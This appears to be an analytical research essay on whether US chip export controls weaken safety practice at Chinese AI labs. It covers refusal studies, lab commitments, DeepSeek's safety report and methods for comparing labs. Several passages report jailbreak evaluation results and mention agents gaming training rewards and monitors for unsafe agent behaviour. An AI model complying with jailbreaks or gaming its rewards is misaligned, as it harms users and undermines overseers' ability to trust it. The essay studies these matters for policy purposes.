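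People who blame chip limits can reasonably reply that a shortage removes only optional work. Suppose a lab has 100 units of staff time and compute for safety, and content rules take up 70, leaving 30 for voluntary work. If a chip shortage cuts the total to 75, the lab still has to spend 70 on content, so its voluntary work falls to 5 units while its compliance looks perfect. Another lab might have all the chips it wants but managers who never set aside more than 75 units, and it would look the same from outside.

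A new rule would help separate chip constraints from other causes. If Beijing required tests for weapons risk and labs complied within months, with no more chips than before, that would show they had enough chips for those tests all along. Some might still have run the tests voluntarily if chips had been plentiful. The ethics committees offer an early comparison that doesn't involve chips. If every lab soon has a committee but still no whistleblower policy, the obvious difference between the two will be enforcement.

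The Chinese state could probably enforce tests for extreme risks if it wanted to. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators already make companies follow content rules far more onerous than the American or European rules on catastrophic risk. It says China could, like California, New York and the European Union, require companies to publish safety policies and test new models for dangerous capabilities.

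Enforcement also affects labs with plenty of chips. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five American labs in its Index published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. American labs' lead over Chinese labs in published safety policies may therefore be partly due to different laws.

### Political and dangerous requests in the same models

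If labs put their effort where the state directs it, their models should refuse political requests more reliably than dangerous ones. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested this on four Chinese models, from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and four American ones. The test used 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating elections or staging a coup, and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity.

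The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests than on the others. With only eight models, that could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least that large. The result also depends on the choice of American models. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference becomes −0.9 points.

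The political requests were also a poor match for Chinese content rules, which target citizens organising against the state more than would-be dictators. A second experiment used a closer match: requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

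| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it withheld that help and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people far more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government.

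The effect of naming China was much smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese. In Chinese, models often gave vague or heavily qualified answers instead of refusing, but counting those answers as refusals closed only part of the difference between the languages. An earlier study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), also found that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions.

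Chip limits evidently did not stop these labs from building models with finely targeted political refusals. Moonshot's K2.6 refused to help with a lawful petition in China, but its later K3 tried to develop exploits when government testers asked it to. The models and tests differed, but both models came from the same lab under chip controls.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern. Censored training data could produce some of it without any effort by the lab, and American models, which are not subject to Chinese regulation, also refused more when a request concerned China. The researchers also found that the models with the highest refusal rates were not the hardest to manipulate, so strict content rules don't necessarily produce strong safeguards.

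They also ran into a separate content check on Alibaba's service, which blocked some requests outright. Alibaba has enough compute to run this check despite the controls, which weakens the idea that Chinese labs lack the compute for filters, at least for a company with its own cloud.

No study has compared how often many Chinese models refuse political requests with how often they refuse serious requests about cyberattacks or biology. Researchers could add such requests to Liu's second experiment and repeat it whenever a topic is added to the standard. If refusals rose soon after a rule changed, while the labs' chip supply stayed the same, the rule would be the likelier cause.

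### What the labs have promised

Chinese labs have also made voluntary commitments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks and say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Zhipu was among the original signatories. More than a year later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Zhipu still had not published a framework in July 2026.

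China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to the state think tank CAICT, released similar commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, repeated the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the second time. This is hard to interpret, since a lab may not sign because it dislikes the commitments, can't keep them, or hasn't got round to signing.

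Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has done more than the companies. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced models. They also tested Chinese and foreign models using the framework and published the results. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step, because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception and the spread of biological or chemical weapons.

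The laboratory's work shows that a Chinese organisation could run such tests under US export controls. But it isn't a typical lab, because the state funds it, evaluation is one of its main jobs, and it faces less commercial pressure than Moonshot. Paul Triolo, in the report by Graylin and colleagues, also found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically influence regulators.

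The companies became more active on safety in the second half of 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over safety concerns, and that an analyst at Concordia AI believed this was a first for a Chinese lab. In October, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on offensive cyber work in Kimi, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards.

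These steps came around the time that Chinese officials began to speak more openly about extreme risks and prepare for talks with Washington. They suggest that labs can change their safety practices while chips are still scarce. But the labs' models had also become more dangerous, and some labs may have gained compute during the year, so the timing alone does not show that officials caused the change.

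### Safety staff and company culture

Safety team sizes are hard to compare between China and the United States, though they would be a useful measure of labs' priorities. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an *anquan* team may work on political content, fraud or network security, and every large service needs such staff because of the content rules. Counting all of them would make Chinese labs look well staffed, but labs rarely publish the job descriptions needed to count only people who work on dangerous capabilities or loss of control. For example, it isn't clear from the creation of ByteDance's new department how many people moved into it from existing teams.

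Many researchers in China study AI safety. Concordia AI has collected more than 700 technical safety papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025, or about 22 a month. The twelve recent papers listed in its April 2026 newsletter come mostly from universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three list an author from a company (China Mobile, Tencent or ByteDance), and none lists one from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu or MiniMax. The newsletter includes only selected papers and omits some authors, so it can't establish how much safety research the labs do. But it suggests that much of China's safety expertise is outside the companies that build the leading models.

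Some of this research would save the labs work. Researchers at Fudan University built a system that automatically generates test environments for agents, which could reduce the engineering time needed for testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory released a set of free models that monitor agents for unsafe behaviour, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so having the smallest monitor process every token once would add roughly 8% to the compute needed to run V4-Pro.

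A lab can still find it hard to hire people from this pool. Safety researchers may prefer universities, and other labs may offer them better pay to work on capabilities. Chip constraints could add to the difficulty if researchers avoid companies where they would have to queue for compute. A survey of Chinese researchers who turned down jobs at the labs could detect any such indirect effect of the controls.

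Attitudes inside the companies may also discourage hiring. Graylin found that people across Chinese labs define artificial general intelligence as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. People who expect a very capable tool have less reason to fear losing control of it than people who expect an independent superintelligence. Graylin also found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. These are one visitor's impressions, and people at a trade conference may tell a foreigner what suits their employer. Still, they suggest a reason for weak testing that more chips would not remove.

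### Which differences came before the chip rules

Chip limits cannot have caused anything that existed before October 2022, when the first of the current rules appeared. The state's focus on content clearly predates those rules. Liu and colleagues cite research from 2013 and 2014 that found Chinese censors removed calls for collective action more readily than criticism of the government. Private internet companies already did much of the censoring at the time. Today's models also restrict calls for collective action more than criticism, although they still refuse a good deal of ordinary criticism of the government.

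Some of the difference in company culture also predates the chip rules. OpenAI published a charter in 2018 that committed it to safety research, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a central aim. Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance all existed by then, and comparing their early hiring and publications with those of the American labs would show how far apart they already were. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no record from before the rules because they date from 2023, so the nearest substitute is their founders' earlier careers.

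For published safety frameworks, however, timing does not rule out chips as a cause. Neither the Chinese nor the American labs had one in October 2022, and the gap opened while the chip rules were in force, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023. The calculation that a framework takes almost no compute is a better argument against chips as the cause.

Official interest in extreme risks has grown as the controls have tightened. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* described domestic standards in 2023 as mostly concerned with security and robustness, and cited one reference to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as a sign of growing attention. By 2025, TC260's framework covered weapons and loss of control. If the controls discouraged official interest, something else increased it by more, and the rapid progress of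 AI is an obvious candidate.

### How the controls may have shaped the rules

Export controls could also affect what labs do by changing what Chinese regulators care about. A possible example is TC260-003, whose February 2024 version added a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. This was not in the draft of October 2023, the month the United States tightened its chip rules. The timing fits a response to the controls, but Beijing had already worried about dependence on foreign technology for years. Even if the controls prompted the clause, it concerns where chips come from and would not directly weaken tests for dangerous capabilities.

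Beijing has also begun to restrict AI exports. In October 2026 Concordia AI analysed the new controls and said they would not end the release of open-weight models. Graylin had suggested that summer that such controls would mean Beijing was adopting the kind of restrictions it condemns. If Chinese officials start to treat advanced models as strategic goods, they may examine them more closely before release, which could improve testing but make the results more secret.

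US export controls have probably damaged some scientific contact. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a hub for AI research and part of China's safety association, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers with the organisations it names. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects a chilling effect because the boundary between permitted discussion and technology transfer is unclear. Selling China more chips while leaving the academy on the list would not repair this harm, because it comes from the policy rather than from any lab's lack of compute.

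Contact has continued through other routes. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British government's evaluation software, for its 2025 risk tests. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to hold AI safety talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware leaves those talks vulnerable to suspicion about each side's intentions. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

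US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes nearly the opposite view. He told CNBC that the two countries could have useful discussions about AI because the United States was ahead, according to ClawdBytes' *US-China talks to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these AI models* (2026). If that is right and the controls help to preserve the lead, they may have led Beijing to join talks. Bessent has an interest in defending American policy, though, and the rivalry that produced the controls would have strained cooperation even without them.

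## Comparing practice before and after chip rules changed

If a shortage of chips weakens safety practice, Chinese labs should do less safety work after the United States tightens its chip rules and more after it loosens them. The United States has changed the rules at least seven times since 2022, so analysts have many dates to compare. But the labs' compute rarely changed on those dates, while other influences on safety practice often did.

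### What each change did to supply

| Date | Change in US rules | Effect on Chinese labs' supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are both powerful and fast to connect | Ended legal imports of Nvidia's A100 and H100, but not of versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer matters; weaker chips and 43 more countries covered | Ended sales of the slower-connecting A800 and H800 |
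| December 2024 | Ban on advanced memory; more companies blacklisted | Little at first; less memory for Huawei's AI chips later |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Stopped sales of the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | Reopened legal supply, but Beijing discouraged buyers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Allowed sales of a much stronger chip, on conditions |
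| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Threatens rented compute |

The 2022 rule left a large gap. It restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Nvidia slowed the connections to stay below the limit of 600 gigabytes a second, selling China the A800 at 400 and the H800 at 300. Chinese labs could buy nearly the same processing power for another year, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s.

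The December 2024 ban covered high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to a processor and supplies it with data. Huawei's best AI chips depended on such memory from Samsung. The ban could therefore reduce a lab's compute only if the lab used Huawei chips, and only after Huawei ran short of memory. The same update added 140 companies to the Entity List, including some from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

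The United States both tightened and loosened its chip rules in 2025 and early 2026. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then reversed the restriction and agreed with Nvidia in August 2025 that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December, the president announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 there, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule requires an outside laboratory to test the chips in the United States and limits the volume sold to China to half of what American customers receive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

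Permission to sell did not guarantee deliveries, because Beijing had its own objections. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, about two weeks after the American reversal. In September it reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. A shortage caused by Beijing would leave a lab just as short of compute, but it does not count as a chip constraint here.

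The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in January 2025, never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A study that treated January 2025 as a tightening would measure the effect of a rule that the government never enforced.

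### Why compute did not change on the same dates

A lab keeps the chips it already has when imports are banned, so any shortage develops gradually. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and plans to double that number every year. If a complete ban stops it from getting more, it will have half as many as planned after one year and a quarter after two. Comparing its safety practice a few months before and after the ban would therefore reveal little about the effect of the shortage, even if the shortage eventually did serious harm.

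Stockpiling delays the shortage further, and CSIS found evidence of significant stockpiling in China after the 2022 rules. Smuggling also kept chips coming, and CSIS describes bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for a study because labs have strong reasons to hide them, so a lab's known compute could fall while its real compute stayed the same.

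Other companies rented access to chips they could not import. The speech-recognition firm iFlyTek, which the United States had blacklisted, rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that American law did not clearly cover such rentals. Nvidia chips abroad were also decisive in the development of a leading model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later").

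Labs can also react before a rule exists. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as already "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service". The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance*. The Commerce Department issued its own rule ten months later, which the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* called "long-awaited". So any lab that rented chips abroad had plenty of time to prepare.

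Advance notice of a rule can reverse the sign of its measured effect. Imagine a lab that normally scores 30 for safety practice. It expects to lose its rented chips in November, so it rushes to train its next model, and its score drops to 26 by October. After the rule takes effect, the score settles at 28 by the following spring. Comparing October with spring shows a 2-point improvement, although the rule has left the lab 2 points below its normal score.

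The date that matters is therefore the date on which a lab's usable compute changed. Analysts usually know only the date of the rule.

### What the comparison group has to do

Comparing safety practice at Chinese labs before and after a chip rule mixes the rule's effect with the effects of everything else that changed over the period. A difference-in-differences estimate is meant to remove those other effects by subtracting the change at labs the rule did not affect.

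The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new rule, both groups' scores would have changed by the same number of points. The groups can start at different levels. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns what the Chinese labs would have done without the rule. Scores from before the rule can only make it more or less plausible.

Suppose Chinese labs average 30 points out of 100 before a new chip rule and 25 a year later, while closed American labs rise from 50 to 60. The estimated effect is

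(25 − 30) − (60 − 50) = −15.

The Chinese labs lost only 5 points, but the method assumes they would otherwise have gained 10 like the Americans.

Suppose the gap between the groups had already widened by 6 points in the year before the rule. If it would have widened by another 6 anyway, the new rule accounts for only −9 points. If the comparison group is also changed to Western labs with open-weight models, which fell from 40 to 37, the estimate shrinks to −2.

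| Comparison | Assumed Chinese score without the rule | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American labs | 30 + 10 = 40 | 25 − 40 = −15 |
| Closed American labs, allowing for the earlier trend | 30 + 10 − 6 = 34 | 25 − 34 = −9 |
| Open-weight Western labs | 30 − 3 = 27 | 25 − 27 = −2 |

The Chinese scores are the same in every row, but an analyst who chose the comparison after seeing the results could report a severe shortfall or almost none.

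None of the three estimates is automatically the best. The open-weight labs share a business model with most of the Chinese labs, which makes parallel trends more believable. But if chip shortages pushed the Chinese labs towards open release, this comparison leaves out part of the harm the shortages did. Adjusting for the earlier trend could also leave out some of the harm, because chip rules have been in force since 2022 and an older rule may have caused some of the 6-point widening. In that case, −9 would be a fair estimate of the newest rule's effect but would understate the effect of the controls as a whole.

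The rule may also affect the American labs. If export controls slow Chinese competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic may feel less pressure to rush and test more carefully. Their scores would rise because of the controls, and the method would wrongly count that rise as harm to Chinese practice.

Adding more labs wouldn't solve all of this. Every Chinese lab comes under a new US chip rule on the same day, so the comparison can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that affects all the labs around that day, such as a new Chinese regulation.

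### The real record

An analyst would most like to study the first chip rule, since it ended a period without comparable controls on AI chips. It is also the hardest to study, because DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist and most of the safety practices that reviewers now score had hardly begun anywhere. A few of today's Chinese developers did have large models by then. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-130B with Tsinghua University in August 2022.

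Published safety frameworks show what can go wrong. Take only companies that already existed in October 2022. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had no framework then, and neither did Alibaba or Zhipu. By July 2026 all four American companies had one and neither Chinese company did. Measured as the share of labs with a framework, the estimate is

(0% − 0%) − (100% − 0%) = −100 percentage points.

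That is the largest effect the method could produce, and it concerns a document that takes almost no compute to write. The parallel-trends assumption fails because American labs faced pressure from their own founders, Western governments and later new laws, and there is no reason to think Chinese labs would have responded the same way with more chips.

Most of the other rule changes also coincided with events that could have affected safety practice by themselves.

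| Chip rule | What else happened around the same time |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and China issued its generative AI rules in 2023 |
| October 2023 | China's standards committee drafted its safety requirements; the first American frameworks appeared |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments |
| April 2025 | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time |
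| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI published its outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |

ChatGPT's arrival especially complicates the comparison because it affected the two countries differently. It turned language models into a consumer business, set off a race to release them and drew regulators' attention. Chinese regulators responded with rules on content, and American companies with voluntary promises about extreme risks. Subtracting the American change from the Chinese one therefore removes ChatGPT's effect on American labs, which differed from its effect on Chinese labs.

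Safety norms also became stricter worldwide. A lab could publish more about safety in 2025 than in 2023 because customers, journals and foreign governments had come to expect it, and this would hide harm from the chip rules in a simple before-and-after comparison. Comparing against American labs is supposed to correct for the trend, but those labs helped create the new norms and so probably changed faster than other labs would have.

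Most of the safety scores an analyst would use to check earlier trends begin in 2025, and their criteria have changed since. So difference-in-differences can't yet give a credible estimate of how the 2022 to 2024 chip controls affected safety practice. A change at a single lab can be more informative if there is some evidence of what caused it.

### DeepSeek's safety report in *Nature*

DeepSeek disclosed much more about safety in September 2025 than in January, while still under chip controls. In January it released R1 with a technical paper that described safety training but contained no safety evaluation. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with an ethics statement and a detailed safety report.

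According to the new paper, DeepSeek trained a separate model to judge whether answers were safe, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used this model as one source of reward while training R1, so it must have done this work before release. Outsiders who judged the company by its January paper would have missed most of this work.

For the safety report, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 subjects, from gambling to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. An OpenAI model graded the answers. DeepSeek tested its own models both alone and with the filter it runs on its official service. It tested the American models with whatever protections their developers had in place.

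| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

These are unflattering figures for a company to publish about its own model. They agree fairly well with later American tests, in which the downloaded R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The filter made a very large difference, though partly by refusing 87.3% of the jailbreak questions outright.

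DeepSeek's filter first checks each user's question against a list of keywords. Only flagged conversations go to DeepSeek-V3, which compares them with 11 safety standards and decides whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek says it chose this design to balance effectiveness and efficiency. Scarce compute may have influenced the type of filter, but it did not prevent DeepSeek from having one. Content rules are a likely reason for the filter, since Chinese services have to keep a keyword library anyway.

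The tests needed very little compute. The largest set had 9,330 questions in 50 languages. Even if R1 generated 10,000 tokens per question, running the set would cost little more than $100, based on the earlier estimates for V3, which has the same number of active parameters. DeepSeek could have afforded this in January as easily as in September.

Peer review is the best-documented reason for the change. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety and training data in response to reviewers' comments. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent and argued that it is very hard to tell whether models pose risks without such openness. DeepSeek may have had other motives, since R1 had made it famous and Cisco had publicly broken the model's safeguards within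 days of its release.

The dates in the report support the idea that outside pressure prompted at least some new testing. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. In April, it copied comparison scores from a public leaderboard, including scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before release, but it made these comparisons too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

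More disclosure did not clearly lead to stronger safeguards. DeepSeek had already begun the comparisons when, in May 2025, it released R1-0528, the version that did so badly in the American test. The two tests used different questions and jailbreaks, so we can't use them to tell whether the model got better or worse. Still, the results show that a lab can greatly improve what it publishes while its downloadable model remains easy to misuse.

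None of the report's 28 subjects was devoted to biological weapons or loss of control, and it included no tests of R1 as an agent. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher who criticized the study called for independent audits and structured documentation of training data. Journal reviewers can ask for more evidence, but they check a manuscript long after the company has released the model.

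DeepSeek did not publish such reports consistently. Its 2026 reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash have no safety section, although it did commission the outside assessment of V4 Pro. The more detailed safety disclosures thus appeared when someone outside the company helped review the model. This is only one lab, but chip supply explains the sequence poorly. The United States stopped H20 sales during the *Nature* review, shortly before disclosure improved, and made H200 sales possible before DeepSeek released the V4 report without a safety section.

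DeepSeek's case shows that a lab under chip controls can greatly improve its safety disclosure within eight months when a respected outsider asks. It does not rule out that more chips would also have helped. With twice the compute, the company might have added agent tests or used its stronger filter on every conversation.

### Would extra chips go to safety?

Researchers can also compare practice before and after chip rules are loosened. If a lab isn't testing its models because it lacks compute, it is likely to use some of the added compute for testing.

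The labs' known plans focus on larger models. Moonshot reportedly wants more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a model significantly larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). It also had new customers waiting to subscribe. Z.ai has designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. That is four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4.

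Any AI company, even a careful one, would use most of its new chips to train larger models and serve more users. Safety tests need so little compute that the company could run them as well. If a lab received 10,000 H200s and set aside 1% of them for safety, those 100 chips would provide 876,000 chip-hours in a year, enough to run the deliberately oversized network-attack test about 60 times. A useful comparison would therefore check whether even a small share of the new compute goes to safety.

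If none did, a defender of the chip claim could still reply that the lab remained short of compute. Moonshot could receive thousands of chips, use them all profitably, and still have customers it couldn't serve. This is a fair reply for filtering, which permanently takes a share of serving compute. It is a weak one for a set of test questions that costs a few dollars, because a lab that skips those to save compute is giving safety a lower priority than other uses of its chips.

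Loosening chip rules may not undo any harm that tightening them did. A study that found no improvement after the H200 decision would therefore show only that extra chips don't restore safety practice quickly. The earlier shortage might still have damaged it.

Comparing safety practice before and after the H200 decision has not yet shown whether chip access affects it. Chinese labs' safety activity increased in the second half of 2026, but official attention and the models' abilities grew at the same time, and there is no public count of the H200s each lab received.

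Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases may help researchers separate the effects of a compute shortage from those of American hostility, because it can leave a lab short of compute even when Washington is willing to sell. If the lab then does less safety testing, the shortage is a better explanation than hostility, since US policy has become friendlier. If safety practice suffers only when Washington tightens its rules, hostility is the better explanation. The comparison is imperfect because officials who tell labs which chips to buy may also be telling them what to work on, and engineers have to spend time moving to Chinese chips.

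### What the November 2026 rule could show

The rule on remote access may offer the best before-and-after comparison yet, because a lab can lose rented chips much faster than its own chips wear out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting compute in third countries.

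Suppliers now need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power, which Cornelißen puts at about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies when an existing data centre changes its use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

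The threshold happens to fall between what safety tests need and what training a flagship model needs. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, nearly three times the threshold. On 750 such chips, V3's main training would have taken about five months, and V4-Pro's would have taken more than a year at the same efficiency. The oversized network-attack test would take about 19 hours on the same 750 chips. Chinese customers of the same data centre may have to share the allowance, but a lab could rent from several unconnected data centres.

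The rule therefore makes it much harder to train large models on rented chips but leaves enough unlicensed compute for most safety tests. If labs stop testing anyway, they have chosen to use the remaining compute for other things. That would still be an effect of the chip rule, since the labs would have run the tests without it, but they would have stopped because they gave other work priority, not because they lacked the compute to test.

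Early signs suggest that demand has shifted. Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to a headline in The Business Times, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from its level at the end of October. Neither sign shows how much compute any particular lab has lost.

The reported expectations for new models suggest a real loss. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute and slowed down as much as it expects, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. It later hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

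The rule is not the only cause of these delays. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The November rule also covers more than rented compute. It adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for some Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. An analyst could estimate the effect of the whole package but would struggle to isolate the effect of the part on rented compute.

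A slower release schedule also makes tests per release a better measure of care than tests per year. Suppose Moonshot releases two major models a year and runs ten safety tests on each. If it then releases one model a year and uses some of the extra time to run 14 tests on it, the yearly total falls by 30%, from 20 to 14, even though each model gets 40% more tests. With one release a year, however, there would be very few observations, and K4 would differ from K3 in size and ability as well as in the chips available.

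Sorting models by release date can also put them in the wrong group. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect. It must have done almost all of the training and testing before then, so GLM-5.4 belongs in the "before" group.

The competing explanations predict different patterns over the next year:

| If the main cause is | Then after the rule |
|---|---|
| Lack of compute | Labs that lose rented chips cut long agent tests and filtering, while their written policies stay the same |
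| Overstretched engineers | The same labs also cut other engineering-heavy safety work, and it recovers when engineers become free |
| Pressure to release openly | Labs that can't serve their users publish weights sooner, with less time for testing |
| American hostility | Disclosure and foreign contact decline even at labs that rented no chips abroad |
| Low priority or weak regulation | Models arrive later, but testing of each one hardly changes |

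Some of these patterns can occur together, and a lab could also improve its practice because a regulator or customer demanded it. The table is most useful if researchers commit now to their predictions, comparison group and outcome. Otherwise they will again be tempted to choose among −15, −9 and −2 after seeing the scores.

Some measurements will be impossible to make later, so researchers should collect them before the 90 days run out:

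- how much compute each lab uses each month, divided into owned, rented and domestic chips;
- results from one unchanging set of safety tests, run on both the downloadable model and the lab's own online service;
- copies of every policy, model report and safety-related job advertisement;
- the number of days between the end of training and release, for small updates as well as flagships;
- the same records for open-weight developers outside China, such as Mistral and Meta.

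The online services are the most urgent to test, because a lab can replace its filters at any time, while its old weights remain available.

Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* already provides a partial record of disclosure, and it draws on the *Nature* material for its account of how DeepSeek trained its models. If researchers asked the same questions again in 2027, they could see whether the company had become more secretive since the rule. Compute will be much harder to track, because the labs that rent the most chips abroad now have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about it.

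## Comparing labs with unequal access to chips

A new US chip rule applies to every Chinese lab on the same day, but some labs have far more chips than others. If a shortage weakens safety practice, the labs with more chips should have stronger safety practices. All of the labs have the same regulator, so differences in national law can't explain why some have stronger practices than others.

To check this prediction, an analyst needs a compute figure and a safety score for each lab. No Chinese lab publishes a full account of its compute, and the Future of Life Institute has graded only three of the seven largest developers.

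### How many chips each lab has

The best estimates cover China as a whole. They convert every chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips from each source.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
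| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips in data centres abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that Google alone holds about 5 million.

A second ChinaTalk article, Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from users and training runs and also arrives at 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the total depends on an assumed utilization rate. Corvino finds enough work for about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

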